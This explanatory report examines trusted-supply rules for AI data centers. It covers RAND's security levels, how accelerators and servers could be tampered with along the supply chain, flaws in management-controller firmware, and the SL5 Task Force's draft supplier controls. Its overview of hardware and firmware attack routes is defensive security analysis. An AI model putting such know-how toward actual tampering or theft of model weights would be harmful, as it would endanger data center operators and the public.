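# Trusted-supply requirements for high-security AI data centers

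## What the requirements protect and how an AI server is made

Trusted-supply requirements are rules about where a data center's hardware may come from and how the operator must check it. Governments have long applied such rules to military and intelligence systems. Since 2024 several groups have proposed them for the data centers that train and run the most capable AI models, because they expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal or damage those models. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published five security levels for AI models in 2024. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for American hardware and new security standards. In 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest level, issued a draft standard.

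*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists five main components of an AI data center: computing hardware, storage, networking, power and cooling. The argument over trusted supply is mostly about the computing and networking equipment. That means servers, the accelerators inside them (chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units, or GPUs), the switches that connect the servers, and the firmware, which is the low-level software stored in each device to start it and control its hardware.

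### Model weights and the reasons to take or damage them

These rules mainly protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, described them as "massive matrices" that mostly sit in data centers, although some AI companies still kept copies on researchers' laptops. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

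RAND (2024) concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the data, algorithmic work and computation that went into training. The computation reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models have since replaced both, but a thief still pays for none of the training. To run the stolen model, the thief needs only computers, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

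*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a stolen weight file gives whoever obtains it a working capability immediately, while a stolen research idea is worth less to a thief who lacks chips and engineers. Thiergart pointed out that the new owner can also retrain the model to remove its safety restrictions. The developer then has no say in who uses the model or for what.

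Sabotage is a separate motive, which Thiergart thinks would persist even if China caught up and had little left to steal. Her reasoning depends on the forecast that once AI models do most AI research, progress may speed up so sharply that a delay of weeks or months decides who leads. A rival would then gain a great deal from a hidden fault that slowly wastes an opponent's computing power. If the forecast is wrong, this motive is weaker, though theft would still be attractive as a way to save money and time.

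*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, connects theft with sabotage. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including some national security professionals who thought China might first copy a leading American model and then sabotage the company that built it. The report also describes an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could close a $2 billion data center for more than six months. The published version omits the method, but the target was part of the building's infrastructure, so rules about where accelerators come from would not have prevented the attack.

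An attacker who uses a tampered part to steal data also needs a way to get the data out of the building, while a saboteur may need only a part that fails early or gives slightly wrong results.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

The protection a data center needs depends on who is attacking it. RAND sorted attack operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It defined a matching security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. Operations in each class can do everything that operations in the lower classes can.

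| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal attack infrastructure but no access | SL2: can likely thwart most OC2 operations |
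| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most OC4 operations |
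| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations |

The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker than for the other levels. RAND's experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish such assessments.

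Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions in 2026 but renamed the levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas. The experts they consulted judged tampering with hardware much harder than tampering with software for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who rarely have access to a factory. A state can acquire that access, so the argument over trusted hardware is mainly about OC4 and OC5.

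### From chip design to installation

A company can guard its building well and still install a server that someone altered months earlier in another country. The security of hardware therefore depends on everyone who handled it before the buyer did. RAND lists supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through a supplier's product or service, among nine categories of attack on model weights. It warns that strong defenses against one category do not make up for a gap in another.

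The strictest version of this view comes from a former intelligence official, who told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense is full control of every component, from the mining of its minerals to its installation. They do not name the official, and they redacted the sabotage techniques that might support the claim. They also concede that perfect security is impossible and that a developer in a race has to weigh security against speed. The path of a single accelerator shows how many people such control would have to cover.

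Making a chip begins with design. Engineers describe the chip in code, and software from other companies turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors. Some blocks of the layout come ready-made from outside firms under license. The engineers, software vendors and licensors could each add circuitry that is not in the specification, or weaken a circuit that protects secrets. The design stage ends at tape-out, when the final design is sent for manufacture.

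A foundry then prints the layout onto silicon wafers, layer by layer, over several months. Its process engineers, and the people who make the masks that carry the pattern for each layer, could change the pattern or adjust the process so that chips wear out early. This is difficult because the attacker must understand someone else's finished design well enough to alter it without breaking it. But a changed mask affects every chip the foundry prints with it, and no software update can remove the change.

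Meanwhile, other companies make the accelerator's memory as stacks of chips that will sit beside the processor. The weights pass through this memory whenever the model runs. Staff at the memory maker could alter the circuits that control the memory.

Next, a packaging plant mounts the processor and memory on a common base, connects them and seals the package. For AI chips, this step happens largely in Taiwan, as wafer fabrication does, according to Harris and Harris. Workers at the plant handle bare chips and could swap or add one. The staff who test the finished packages could let a bad unit through.

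The package goes to a board maker, which solders it to a circuit board alongside many cheaper parts, such as voltage regulators, connectors and the memory chips that hold firmware. Those parts come from many suppliers, often through distributors. Someone at any of these firms could substitute a part, which takes far less skill than altering the processor.

At the server factory, workers install the accelerators in a chassis, often eight to a machine, together with ordinary processors, network cards, drives and a main board. They can reach almost everything inside, so an insider could add a hardware implant, which is a malicious change to a chip, board or device.

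Technicians also load firmware, some here and some at earlier plants. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, points out that GPUs, network equipment and the controllers that manage servers each run their own firmware and need separate patch records. The people with access to the firmware include programmers at several companies and anyone who holds the digital keys that mark an update as genuine. They could alter the code before the server ships or years afterwards, because every update loads firmware again.

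Freight companies, warehouse staff, customs officers and resellers handle the finished machine during shipping, and any of them could open it, swap a card or reload its firmware. Eclypsium therefore advises buyers to check that a new device matches its expected configuration when it arrives. Provenance, the documented record of who designed, made, handled and shipped a component, helps a buyer see where tampering could have happened, provided that nobody has falsified the record.

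Finally, installers connect the server, and maintenance staff service it until it is retired. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a malicious person with physical access to an AI data center could damage network equipment, steal intellectual property or sabotage hardware. Harris and Harris note that data centers constantly need replacement components, so an operator who vetted only the first delivery would gradually end up with many unvetted parts.

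Tampering generally gets easier later in the supply chain but affects fewer machines. Altering a chip's mask is very hard but can affect thousands of accelerators, while a warehouse worker can open a server with a screwdriver but can tamper with only one at a time. Firmware is the exception, because one altered update can reach a whole fleet without anyone entering a factory.

### The management controller

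Much of the concern about firmware centers on a small chip on the server's main board, the baseboard management controller. It is in effect a second computer, with its own firmware and usually its own network connection, and administrators use it to run the server remotely. It monitors temperature, voltage and memory errors, switches the machine on and off, and installs firmware updates. It works independently of the server's operating system and stays active when the server is shut down, according to joint guidance from the NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency.

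The NSA called this firmware "highly privileged". An intruder who controls it can disable the features that check a server's start-up code, manipulate data on attached drives and spread malicious code across the network. Ordinary security software runs on the operating system and detects little of what happens beneath it. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that reinstalling the operating system may not help. In a large GPU cluster, thousands of servers share a management network, so one compromised controller could give an intruder a route to many others.

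The chip and its firmware commonly come from different companies. Harris and Harris say that ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm, supplies 70 percent of the world's management controller chips and that every server in Nvidia's DGX line contains one of its chips. The firmware may come from American Megatrends (AMI), a US company. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in an AMI firmware package and built nine working exploits. Many other manufacturers use the same firmware, and Eclypsium's *BMC&C* reports that it is in millions of devices. A buyer who splits an order between two server brands to spread the risk may therefore get the same flaws in both.

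Nobody has suggested that AMI planted these flaws. The difference may matter little to the owner of the weights, since an attacker can use an accidental flaw much like a planted one. CISA (2025) added an AMI flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. It was the first management controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

### What a requirement can test

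A rule that operators must buy from trusted suppliers needs a test for which suppliers count as trusted. The simplest test is nationality, judged by where the company has its headquarters or where its factory is. A buyer can check either from paperwork. The two can differ, as when an American company designs a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes, and neither is evidence of whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone on the production line.

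A test of conduct and ownership covers who controls the supplier, whether a foreign government could compel it to cooperate, how it vets its staff and how quickly it repairs reported flaws. The test can exclude a careless domestic firm or a local subsidiary with a hostile owner, but it requires audits that the supplier must agree to.

A product test examines the device rather than the company that made it. Engineers can inspect the board, analyze the firmware or request attestation, which is cryptographic proof of the device's identity and the firmware it is running. Inspectors find only what they know how to look for. Attestation can show that a controller runs exactly the code its maker approved, but that code may still contain the maker's mistakes.

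These tests can give different results for the management controller. Under a rule that accepted only American suppliers, AMI's firmware would pass and ASPEED's chip would fail. But AMI's firmware would have failed a product test in early 2025, because it contained the flaw that CISA later listed. Harris and Harris object to ASPEED on other grounds. They expect Chinese intelligence to target the company, and they complain that its newer designs have had little independent security review. They want a replacement that is made in America and simple enough to audit easily, which would satisfy two of the tests.

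The same mismatch appeared across whole brands in August 2026, when the security researcher HD Moore presented more than a dozen newly discovered controller flaws. TechSpot reported them in equipment from HPE, Dell and Supermicro as well as from Huawei and Lenovo. A ban on Chinese suppliers would have excluded Huawei and Lenovo but admitted the flawed equipment from the other three. The ban would still have protected buyers from harmful future updates to Huawei's firmware. No inspection can do that, because even if a buyer finds a controller clean today, the safety of its next update depends on who might be able to give Huawei orders.

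## RAND's proposal to buy only from recommended suppliers

RAND's security levels for model weights do not restrict suppliers by nationality. An operator could in principle meet the hardware provisions with servers from any country, although a rule against suppliers accused of espionage would exclude some Chinese companies in practice. The criteria concern the supplier's conduct at SL2 and SL3, and SL4 adds a test of the product. At SL5, well-informed outsiders must also recommend the hardware. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL5 must still carry out every review, audit and test from the levels below.

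### The hardware provisions at each level

SL1 has no rule about hardware suppliers. Staff check the reputation of important software before adopting it, but RAND asks only that hardware be fairly modern and have a root of trust, a protected component that the device's other security checks depend on.

At SL2, the company's security team reviews every new vendor and supplier, whose security standards must meet the company's own requirements. RAND does not say what the reviewer should examine, so a supplier with good paperwork could pass without anyone opening one of its products. The company's deadlines for software updates also apply to firmware at SL2. RAND gives the example of 21 days for security updates on production systems, shortened to seven days for critical updates at SL3.

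At SL3, RAND proposes that the company buy all its work devices, including servers and peripherals, from providers it has reviewed and found to be "relatively secure". RAND suggests, for example, choosing reputable, independent providers and avoiding those facing allegations of espionage or of undermining security. The rule is quick to apply because it doesn't require proof of an allegation, but it can exclude a supplier over a rumor and admit one that a spy agency has secretly penetrated.

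A separate SL3 provision requires an AI company to confirm that a supplier's security matches its own if the supplier's employees, code or services could reach sensitive material such as the weights. This clearly covers a maintenance contractor who logs in to management controllers. Firmware is also code, so on a broad reading the provision covers firmware suppliers such as Nvidia and AMI too.

SL4 requires all hardware to pass a source-code audit and be validated as secure. RAND does not define source code for hardware, but the term presumably covers firmware and the code that describes a chip's design. Vendors treat both as trade secrets, so an audit depends on their cooperation. RAND concedes that network cards and GPUs are "currently a particularly large gap". The gap is serious because the GPU holds the weights while the model runs, and the network card is an obvious way to send them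 out. Under a strict reading, a cluster of unaudited GPUs does not reach SL4, no matter how good its guards and encryption are.

SL4 also requires all traffic between the weights and the outside world to pass through simple, specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary code, so that security does not depend on general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. An auditor can examine such a chip far more thoroughly than a GPU, but the company still depends on a supplier for it.

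SL5 requires that any hardware the company did not develop itself be thoroughly and continuously vetted and recommended by "highly reliable, well-informed, and discriminating ...". RAND's only example is a short list of highly trusted providers from the national security community, which in practice means intelligence and defense agencies.

SL5 has two other provisions for checking hardware. Components critical to the security of the weights need formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. The proof covers only the design, so it would not reveal that a foundry had made something different. Staff must also inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs, unauthorized devices and replaced cables. These inspections should catch tampering with a server after delivery, but a chip altered at the foundry would look normal from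 the outside.

### How RAND assigned measures to levels

RAND based the levels mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND also searched public sources for real cases of each kind of attack. Where it found none, it included an attack if several experts testified that it had happened in secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. RAND ended up with 38 methods, which it calls attack vectors.

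The experts then judged how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, invited corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods. The final scores are a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a calculated average.

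A defensive measure first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it is meant to stop. For example, bribing an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so measures against bribery start at SL3. Training an agent and getting them hired scores 1 for OC1 through OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so measures against it start at SL4.

This rule can explain why a type of protection first appears at a given level, but not how strict it should be. RAND's supplier provisions start at SL2 and tighten at each level after that, and no score shows that SL4 calls for an audit and SL5 for a short list. RAND acknowledges that the levels also reflect repeated consultation, compromises between conflicting advice and the need for several layers of defense. The SL5 hardware rule is therefore best understood as the judgment of experienced people. RAND adds that including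 a measure in the report does not mean every expert supported it.

The cut-off is also lenient. If an OC5 operation had a 15 percent chance of getting a tampered part into a data center, the attack would score 1, and the rule alone would never add a measure against it. Few owners of a leading model would accept that risk, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the attacker's overall chance of success.

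### The case for a list of recommended suppliers

An AI company knows little about what foreign intelligence services have done to its suppliers. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the public never learned of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about. If they are right, the SL3 test relies on a misleading record, because a supplier with no allegations against it may be clean or may have been penetrated by a capable agency that wasn't caught. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, and its customers faced this problem for decades. An agency with its own sources inside a rival service has some chance of telling a clean supplier from a compromised one. It may also learn when a supplier's situation changes, which is a good reason to make the vetting continuous.

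Most other defenses also depend on hardware that hasn't been tampered with. At SL5, RAND wants eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the others. But if the machines that enforce several layers contain the same supplier's altered chip, those layers can all fail together. Confidential computing, which the experts overwhelmingly favored, makes the choice of supplier matter even more. The processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip, and the key never leaves that area. The company therefore relies on the chipmaker, rather than its own administrators, to keep the weights secure.

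A short list would also help the agencies, since they could study a dozen companies far more closely than several hundred. But if a foreign intelligence service learned what was on the list, it would know which companies to infiltrate.

These arguments assume that the people who make the recommendations are competent and on the buyer's side, and neither is certain. The SolarWinds attack, in which intruders used a software supplier to reach its customers, affected the Pentagon and CISA, so government agencies can misjudge their own suppliers. Intelligence agencies secretly owned Crypto AG, and RAND would have the same kind of agency write the list. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have operated against domestic targets. An American company that trusts its government may not mind, but a French or Japanese company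 that adopted an American list would have to trust that American agencies had not kept a way in for themselves. A list is valuable as one filter among several, as in a cumulative system, but it would be a weak guarantee alone.

### What the SL5 wording leaves open

RAND gives two versions of the rule. The summary of SL5 suggests hardware "only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source", so the manufacturer is the one expected to be reliable, whereas the full text, in an appendix, expects this of whoever recommends the hardware. Few commercial manufacturers could show that they were extremely reliable against a state with a billion dollars to spend, but under the full text an ordinary manufacturer can qualify if the right agency recommends its hardware.

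Neither version explains how to recognize a reliable source. Elsewhere RAND often sets specific requirements, such as 256-bit encryption, a 24-hour wait before changes to sensitive code, and a limit of 50 gigabytes leaving an isolated network each month. For hardware suppliers, it does not say what minimum evidence is needed, who should do the vetting, how often to repeat it, or how to remove a supplier from the list. As a result, two companies could apply the rule in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same server maker.

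RAND can fairly point out that it describes the levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offers them to security teams as a rough way to judge how much protection a set of measures gives. An experienced reader using them this way will understand from "highly reliable" that a vendor questionnaire is not enough. A regulator or insurer deciding whether a data center had reached SL5 would need much more than that phrase.

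It is also unclear whether the recommendation applies to companies or products. The rule is about vetting and recommending hardware, but the example is a list of providers. Approving a provider once is much less work than approving each server model and each version of its firmware. But trusted companies ship faulty products, as the controller flaws in HPE and Dell equipment showed in August 2026, so with a list of companies, the SL4 audit would have to check the products themselves.

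Firmware updates make this requirement harder to meet. SL5 keeps the SL3 policy on critical firmware updates, which has a suggested deadline of seven days. It also requires all software to come from, or be recommended by, an "extremely reliable and discriminating source". If firmware counts as software or as part of the hardware, someone has to vet each critical update within about a week. RAND does not say what should happen if vetting takes longer. The company would have to choose between running firmware with a known flaw and installing unvetted code.

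RAND's wording leaves unclear how far down the supply chain the rule applies. "Any hardware" could mean every capacitor, while "providers" suggests the firms that sell to the data center. RAND is clearer about software. At SL4, it warns that a secure program may rely on insecure components from other authors and tells companies to verify the full dependency tree. It gives no similar instruction for the parts inside a server. A company could therefore buy from a recommended server maker without checking who made the management controller or the voltage regulators.

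If the rule covered every part, hardly any existing data center could comply. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, and calls this a persistent source of vulnerability to supply-chain attacks. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wants governments to map these dependencies first and then move production to more trusted places. That these dependencies still need mapping suggests that many operators could not list the suppliers a strict rule would require them to vet.

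A workable reading of the SL5 rule would cover only the parts that can read the weights, send data or control other parts. RAND similarly limits formal verification to components critical to the security of the weights. This reading would also fit the report's scope, since RAND studied theft and left protection against sabotage to others. A voltage regulator with no means of communication is of little use for stealing a model, but one that fails on command could ruin an expensive training run. To prevent sabotage as well, the rule would have to cover many more suppliers.

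The exemption for hardware developed "internally" has a similar problem. Google designs its own accelerators but relies on outside foundries to make them. If "developed" means designed, such a chip needs no recommendation, even though outside companies process the wafers, make the memory and assemble the package. A recommended vendor's chip from the same foundry would face a stricter test. If "developed" includes manufacture, the exemption covered none of the leading AI companies' advanced accelerators when RAND wrote, because none of those companies had a foundry that could make them.

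It would make more sense to treat the foundry, the memory maker and the packaging plant as hardware providers that each need a recommendation. Designing a chip in-house would still have some value, because the company would know what the chip was supposed to contain and could audit its own code without a vendor's permission. But the company would continue to depend on outsiders for manufacturing, design software and licensed circuit blocks.

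### Why SL5 was out of reach in 2024

RAND said in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all the measures. A company would need that help to follow the supplier rule, since the list of recommended suppliers has to come from the government. RAND's own explanation was broader. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

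For models that serve customers, RAND wanted a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run the model and allow limited further training, but have no function for releasing the weights. It would be modeled on the hardware security module, which banks and certificate authorities use to guard cryptographic keys. RAND knew of no existing version and listed several unsolved design questions, such as whether and how one device should be able to copy the weights to another. The hardware rule would apply to the new device from the start, so an AI company would have to develop it in-house or find a maker that could get the required recommendation.

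The experts' disagreement about SL4 and SL5 affects the case for the supplier rule. Those who thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker would presumably see no need for a short list, because reputable suppliers would be good enough. Those who thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation might still want the list to make an attack somewhat harder, but they would not expect it to provide the protection SL5 is meant to provide. The full rule makes most sense to someone who believes that the most capable states can corrupt an ordinary supplier but will often fail to corrupt a carefully chosen one.

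The experts also disagreed about how feasible supply-chain attacks are. RAND called their estimates "very varied", but found little disagreement about ordinary hacking. The experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. The SL5 hardware rule therefore depends on the estimates they agreed on least. They found it easier to agree on which measures belonged at each level than on which mattered most, so the rule's place in SL5 is not evidence that they thought it especially important.

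The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, RAND reports that experts disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a limit in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A purchasing rule interferes less with researchers' daily work. Its drawbacks would be higher prices, delays and a narrower choice of hardware, which RAND did not estimate.

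### RAND's later work

RAND's 2026 report on protecting research ideas left the supplier provisions for weights unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their levels for ideas, ISL1 to ISL5, as an extension of the weight levels and list only measures that are new or substantially different. A company that wants to protect its research must first meet a suitable level for its weights. The SL5 supplier rule and its ambiguities therefore carry over to the levels for ideas.

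The additions show how RAND's thinking about hardware has changed. At ISL3, staff periodically select sensitive devices for deep inspection, auditing the firmware and, where appropriate, taking the device apart layer by layer to look for hidden radios, storage or keyloggers. In the 2024 scheme, rigorous device inspection began only at SL5 and focused on visible signs of tampering.

ISL4 also requires the hardware vendor or a reputable third party to verify that nobody intercepted the equipment and tampered with it on the way to the buyer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "independent verification", but a vendor that checks its own deliveries is hardly independent, and an attacker may have recruited its inspectors. The measure has a narrower purpose than the 2024 SL5 rule because it does not address tampering at the factory.

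Under ISL4, the company also replaces critical hardware often, before too many vulnerabilities accumulate. This limits how long an undiscovered implant can operate, but it also means more deliveries, each of which could be tampered with and needs checking.

The largest departure from the 2024 rule is at ISL5, where the most sensitive groups of projects get their equipment from different vendors, factories or cloud accounts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reason that an attacker who has corrupted one supply chain should not gain access to everything. The 2024 rule is meant to keep bad suppliers out, but separation limits the damage if one gets in. A company could do both if the list of recommended suppliers were long enough, but it could not separate accelerators by vendor if the list had only one accelerator maker. Buying different server brands would also give less separation than it appears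 to if the servers share AMI firmware or ASPEED controllers.

Using different vendors protects research ideas better than model weights. A company can divide its research into separate projects so that a thief who reaches one learns little about the others. But every complete copy of a model's weights is equally valuable, so if two data centers from different vendors both hold the model, an attacker needs to compromise only one of the two supply chains. For weights, different vendors would help mainly where an attacker had to defeat several layers of defense in the same building, each on different hardware.

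The 2026 report drew on 20 experts, who continued the old disagreement in a new form. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as shielded rooms, were necessary or worth their cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two sides mostly agreed on the facts about risk and expense but disagreed about whether the protection justified the disruption. They did not report a similar split over hardware suppliers, but the supplier rule would also require commercial companies to adopt the practices of intelligence agencies.

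RAND has begun work on a standard for SL3, a level below the one with the short list. The program for a July workshop, issued by NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND titled "RAND SL3 Standard". The title does not show whether the hardware provision has changed. If the standard keeps the 2024 wording, the reputation test will become a formal requirement, and the drafters will have to decide what counts as an allegation of espionage and who judges it. SL3 is also a more immediate target than SL4. In 2025 Thiergart thought that at most a few very advanced companies had started on parts of SL4.

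The effort to write a standard for SL5 has come from outside RAND. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the level's name and aim from RAND's 2024 report.

RAND is now more optimistic about securing one kind of data center. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators can use proven technologies to build highly secure sites today, provided that the sites only run finished models. The design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. According to the report, these constraints rule out many ordinary uses, and it recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This conclusion is consistent with the 2024 statement about SL5, which also had to allow for training, research and service to the public over the internet.

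In the slide deck *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young argue that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". They favor custom facilities with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. That approach would make the SL5 hardware rule easier to apply. A machine that does one job needs fewer parts, which means fewer suppliers to vet, and its critical components may be simple enough for formal verification. Fixed software would also mean fewer firmware updates to check. The company would still need an outside foundry to make the chips, and someone with good information to recommend one.

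## The SL5 Task Force's proposal to control suppliers by contract and inspection

RAND's SL5 rule depends on a list of recommended suppliers that, in practice, only national security agencies could write. The SL5 Task Force proposes controls that an AI company could begin without those agencies. Under its draft standard, the company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, assesses them, puts security terms in their contracts and inspects what they deliver. Most of the instructions come from published US government guidance.

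### The task force and its draft

The task force began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project inside a nonprofit, led by Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. In May 2025, Thiergart said it had around 40 people. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues counted 100 people on the technical side alone, including engineers from leading AI companies, government security specialists and data center operators.

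The SL5 Task Force aims to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them do so within six months of deciding to. No company could design and install new accelerators in six months, so the plan works only if the hardware a company already owns can meet the standard. The first version therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and vetting staff.

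The draft assumes an attacker from RAND's highest class, OC5, with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research. It has a broader scope than RAND's 2024 report, covering research secrets and model inputs and outputs as well as weights, and it aims to prevent corruption and disruption as well as theft. It therefore has to cover many more suppliers.

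The contributors who agreed to be named include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed does not imply endorsement. They report that chip providers also took part, but the list, which was still incomplete in March 2026, includes nobody from Nvidia or AMD, whose cooperation the plan would need.

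Thiergart and colleagues kept the draft's version number at 0.1 when they updated the web edition on June 4, 2026. The July workshop program from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Thiergart on the draft and a separate session on the supply chains of AI data centers. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* that the team is preparing the next version and building a prototype data center with AI companies, and that it wants researchers to study how to buy hardware for such a site. The supplier rules may well change once the team has tried to follow them.

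### An overlay on two federal documents

The draft is an overlay, meaning it adjusts an existing standard for a special use, in this case SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. Many of the controls have blanks, such as how often to review a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues reprint each control word for word, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance for SL5. The company chooses its own values for the rest.

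For hardware suppliers, the SL5 Task Force relies on SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), a companion document that explains how to apply NIST's catalog of security controls to supply chains. Of the eleven main hardware controls, eight open with an instruction to apply SP 800-161. The other three contain requirements written for AI, covering contracts, tamper protection and acceptance tests for accelerators.

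### Choosing suppliers and writing their contracts

A buyer would start with the supplier inventory, SR-13, a control that comes from SP 800-161 and does not appear in SP 800-53. NIST limits the inventory to tier-one suppliers, the companies a buyer deals with directly, and asks for a record of each contract, what it supplies, which project uses it and how critical it is. Thiergart and colleagues reprint that text but add guidance that calls for an inventory of "all suppliers". A company that buys Nvidia's DGX servers would list Nvidia under NIST's text, but under the added guidance it would also list ASPEED, whose management controller chip is inside every one of those servers.

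The company then assesses its suppliers under SR-6. The catalog's explanation of this control mentions foreign ownership, control or influence, and the supplier's ability to check its own suppliers. It also suggests using intelligence reports, which a private company rarely has. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "rigorous, continuous assessment" against consistent criteria: security, integrity, resilience, quality, trustworthiness and authenticity. Apart from "rigorous" and "continuous", nearly all of this comes from SP 800-161. Their proposal does not set a passing score or name any kind of ownership that would disqualify a supplier.

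SR-3(1) requires the company to buy from diverse sources. Thiergart and colleagues apply it particularly to critical components "where feasible". If there are too few suppliers, they say the company should use compensating measures, but do not specify any. SP 800-161 adds a useful step that a company could take at once, which is to look for single points of failure among lower-tier suppliers as well as the main ones. This should reveal, for instance, that two server brands use the same AMI firmware.

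Under SR-3(3), the security terms in the main contract must also appear in the subcontracts. A server maker would impose them on its board maker, which would impose them on the firm that loads the firmware. Following SP 800-161, the draft also calls for background research on suppliers four or five steps removed from the buyer. The catalog calls for controls at every tier, but the SL5 guidance, like SP 800-161, applies them only to "relevant" subcontractors and lets the company decide which ones are relevant. In practice, a board maker that buys voltage regulators from a distributor may have no contract with the factory that made them, and a supplier with more orders than it can fill can refuse the terms.

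The developer screening control, SA-21, covers the people who design or handle the hardware. The catalog already lists clearances, background checks, citizenship and company ownership as possible criteria. Thiergart and colleagues add their own five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access up to custody of the weights, and apply them to outside developers. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the person and their references.

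This is hard for a chip company, since many engineers can alter a design, and harder for a foreign foundry. The draft does not specify which level a foundry engineer would need. SP 800-161 suggests that a buyer can check an integrator's screening by requesting summary data. Such data would show that the screening happened but little about the people who passed it. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited, and list standards for screening people outside the United States as an open question.

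### Security features before tape-out

SA-4, on purchase contracts, is the most specific of the supplier controls. SP 800-53 tells buyers to put their security requirements in the contract, and Thiergart and colleagues specify six features for AI accelerators:

- a root of trust with an identity that the maker builds into the hardware
- memory that the accelerator itself can close to the rest of the server
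- encryption of data moving between accelerators
- checks that only authorized code runs
- attestation
- protection against physical tampering

The buyer has to negotiate these features while the chip is still being designed, because once it is on sale, an AI company can only choose among the features its maker has already included. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that adding security to finished silicon is expensive at best and sometimes impossible. It recommends an outside review of the architecture before anyone writes code or sends the design for manufacture.

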